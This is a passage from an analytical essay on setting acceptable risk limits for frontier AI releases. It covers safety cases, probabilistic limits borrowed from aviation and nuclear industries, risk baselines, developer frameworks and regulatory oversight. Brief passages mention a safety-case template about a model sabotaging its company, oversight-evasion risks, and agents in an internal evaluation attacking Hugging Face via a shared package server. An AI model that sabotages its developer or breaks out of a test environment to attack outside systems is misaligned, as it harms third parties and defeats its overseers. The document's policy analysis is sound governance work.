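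Scenario-based estimation is the better choice for the second decision. In the extortion example, it shows which step each safeguard interrupts and how much money that safeguard saves. It is weaker for setting limits because, as discussed earlier, the list of scenarios is incomplete. For this reason, experts at the workshop warned that many current methods may in effect give only a lower bound on risk. If the $20 million limit covered all cyber crime, extortion would use $13.2 million of it and leave $6.8 million for all other types of attack combined, including those nobody had modelled.

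A Bayesian network covers more of the wider system and gives a probability of crossing the threshold, but someone still has to decide how high a probability is acceptable. Covering more also adds parameters that may depend on each other, and going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45. Analysts usually assume the parameters are independent. Jackson and colleagues consider this rarely justified, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection.

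Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing several risk models, as climate scientists do. Suppose three models give marginal losses of $8 million, $15 million and $40 million. The average is $21 million, just over the limit, but the differences between the estimates are more useful because they show the developer which assumption to investigate. If identity checks reduce the loss more than another filter would in all three models, the developer can act on that straight away. The comparison helps much less with deciding whether to release, because two of the estimates are below the limit and one is above it.

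### Stating the decision as a safety case

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the use of safety cases back to safety-critical industries and tie each safety case to a given context. The context matters because an argument that a model is safe behind filters does not show that a stolen copy is safe.

A safety case doesn't remove the need for a limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, so somebody must already have decided what is unacceptable. In the extortion example, the main claim could be that the released model adds no more than $20 million a year to losses. Three supporting claims would be:

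- without safeguards, the model would add no more than $66 million;
- the safeguards stop at least 70% of groups;
- they will go on doing so until the next review.

The risk model provides evidence for the first claim, and the red-team report, however thorough, supports only the second. To support the third, the developer needs continued testing and a plan for what to do if the safeguards start to fail.

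Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2025 that safety cases should come with a level of confidence. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of three supporting claims. If its doubts about the claims are independent, it can be about 73% confident that all three are true. If they aren't, the figure could be from 70% to 90%.

That range affects the decision. Suppose the marginal loss is $13.2 million if the argument is right and $66 million if it is wrong. At 73% confidence, the expected loss is about $27.5 million, which is over the $20 million limit, so the argument doesn't justify a release even though it is probably right. The developer would need about 87% confidence to meet the limit.

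Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit a technology that changes as fast as general-purpose AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature systems, and the method is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. This is a strong objection to relying on a safety case alone, and another reason to include a risk model in it, as Touzet and colleagues suggest.

Safety cases may be most useful where harm is hardest to estimate credibly. Under METR's template, a company whose model can automate AI research must make a safety case that the model won't sabotage the company or set off an unsafe acceleration in AI capabilities. The company doesn't have to estimate the harm in dollars, but a governance board and an outside organisation must both approve the safety case.

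### Fixed rules and probabilities in other industries

Older industries state some of their limits as probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite two examples from Koessler and colleagues. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

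When a risk falls between the two nuclear figures, the operator has to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This requirement gives companies a reason to keep improving, which they would not have after meeting a single limit.

Suppose the extortion rules had a lower limit of $1 million and an upper limit of $20 million. The developer's $13.2 million would fall between them, so the developer would have to consider further safeguards. An identity check that costs $1 million a year and stops another 5% of groups would save $3.3 million, so the developer should add it. A safeguard that costs $50 million and stops another 1% would save only $660,000, so the developer could reasonably leave it out.

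Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five manage risk by combining probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. An example of such a guarantee is that no single failure may cause loss of life. An engineer can check a design against that rule without knowing how often each part fails.

Fixed rules matter even more for AI, because nobody can demonstrate a very low probability by testing alone. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier, a developer would need three billion independent test sessions without a disaster to support a limit of one in a billion sessions. The developer also can't calculate this probability from the failure rates of a model's parts, as engineers can for aircraft. Touzet and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees about a model's behaviour will require new kinds of AI that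 are provably safe.

Developers can already apply fixed rules to the systems around a model. For example, they could require that no single fault can connect an agent in a cyber test to the internet. OpenAI's evaluation in July would have failed that check before it started because of its shared package server, and finding this out would not have required estimating the probability of an attack on Hugging Face.

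Another practice from older industries, ranking protective measures, transfers less well to AI. Safety standards prefer a safe design to a guard, and a guard to a warning label, because people can remove guards and ignore labels. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resembles safe design, but it can be easier to undo than a guard that stays on the developer's servers, because an attacker who has the weights and suitable data may be able to restore the missing knowledge cheaply by retraining the model.

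### Adding up risks and choosing a baseline

A model that stays within the limit for extortion may still pose biological or loss-of-control risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks mostly judge each risk separately and often omit a method for judging the total. The risks are difficult to add together because a financial loss, a death and a violated right have no common unit.

Some industries accept a new risk if the operator has reduced another by at least as much. This rule could be dangerous for AI because a company could use a large reduction in fraud to justify a higher chance of a pandemic, even though the two harms would fall on different people and only the pandemic could kill millions. A safer rule would limit each risk individually as well as the total.

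The choice of baseline can also change the result. European transport rules require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. That works if "existing" has a stable meaning, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, AI developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release is allowed to add $20 million to a baseline that includes the previous release, five releases could add $100 million without any of them breaking the limit. Fixing the baseline at one date would prevent this, but that baseline would become harder to estimate each year.

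Benefits are even harder to include. A model that helps criminals may also help companies fix their software or speed up medical research. Caputo and colleagues think such benefits should count in principle, but would focus on harm until people can measure both well enough to compare them. Until then, people could use an impressive but vague benefit to justify almost any risk.

### How developers have decided

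For now, developers mostly make these decisions themselves. Ziosi and colleagues describe two approaches in developers' 2025 frameworks. Meta would stop developing a model that crossed one of its thresholds and would not release it. Anthropic and OpenAI instead required stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Under this second approach, a company can continue development as long as it can build the next set of safeguards, so it matters much more how well those safeguards are tested.

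The bodies that approve these decisions are mostly internal. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a survey of company policies in 2025, reports that Google DeepMind's safety councils review the response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leadership and a board committee. Members of these bodies know the models well, but they work for or oversee a company that gains from releasing them.

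In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit California and EU law. Its older Preparedness Framework remained the basis for decisions about the most serious risks. The new framework covers models released to the public, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting round oversight. Two months later, agents in an internal evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which shows that how far a framework covers internal use can matter a great deal.

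OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows why a model's tier alone doesn't establish its risk. The company rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, but still released it, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. These decisions can be consistent, because the rating describes what Astra can do and doesn't account for limits on who can use those abilities. OpenAI also published measured results for some safeguards, including the 91.5% refusal rate discussed earlier. To compare that rate with a limit on harm, a reader would also need to know how many people would try to misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

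Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with its eight pathways, is stronger on the causal chain, but its estimates are in words. Raising the overall rating to "low" because of uncertainty was a reasonable use of a safety margin, but without numbers a reader can't tell how large the margin is or how much worse the evidence would have to get before the rating became "moderate".

### Who should set the limit

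The best argument for leaving the limit to developers is that they know most about their models. They have the technical staff, see test results first and can change a threshold within days when a new type of attack appears. A regulator with few specialists might set a limit that is obsolete before it takes effect, or one that companies can meet without reducing harm.

But technical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk other people should bear. In the extortion example, the developer earns the revenue while the losses fall on the companies that criminals attack. Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation should decide how much risk society accepts. They also expect competition to tempt companies to be less careful, most of all with their leading models, which pose the greatest risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration,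 not the airlines or manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Lawmakers have so far only partly defined what level of risk is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This sets a threshold for severity but no limit on probability. A developer with a one in a thousand chance of such an event and another with a one in ten chance would both have a catastrophic risk to report, and the definition can't be used to decide which of them should stop.

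Touzet and colleagues outline a division of labour in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. This seems the best available option, because it keeps the detailed work with the people who know the system and takes the choice of limit away from those who profit from a high one. Governments would also have to supply some of the inputs, since an intelligence agency is better placed than an AI company to estimate how many groups are planning attacks.

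The arrangement depends on the auditors being independent. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many "external" assessments of AI systems, the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Their remedies include pooled funding, a list of auditors that the regulator manages and rotates, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that helps a company build its risk model should not later audit it.

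Regulators can come under pressure too. Experts at the workshop pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines many independent models but works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates can pressure it. A body that set limits for AI would face similar pressure from governments that want their own companies to lead. If it published the limit, the baseline and the reasons for both before anyone knew which models would pass, it would be harder to adjust them later to suit a particular release.
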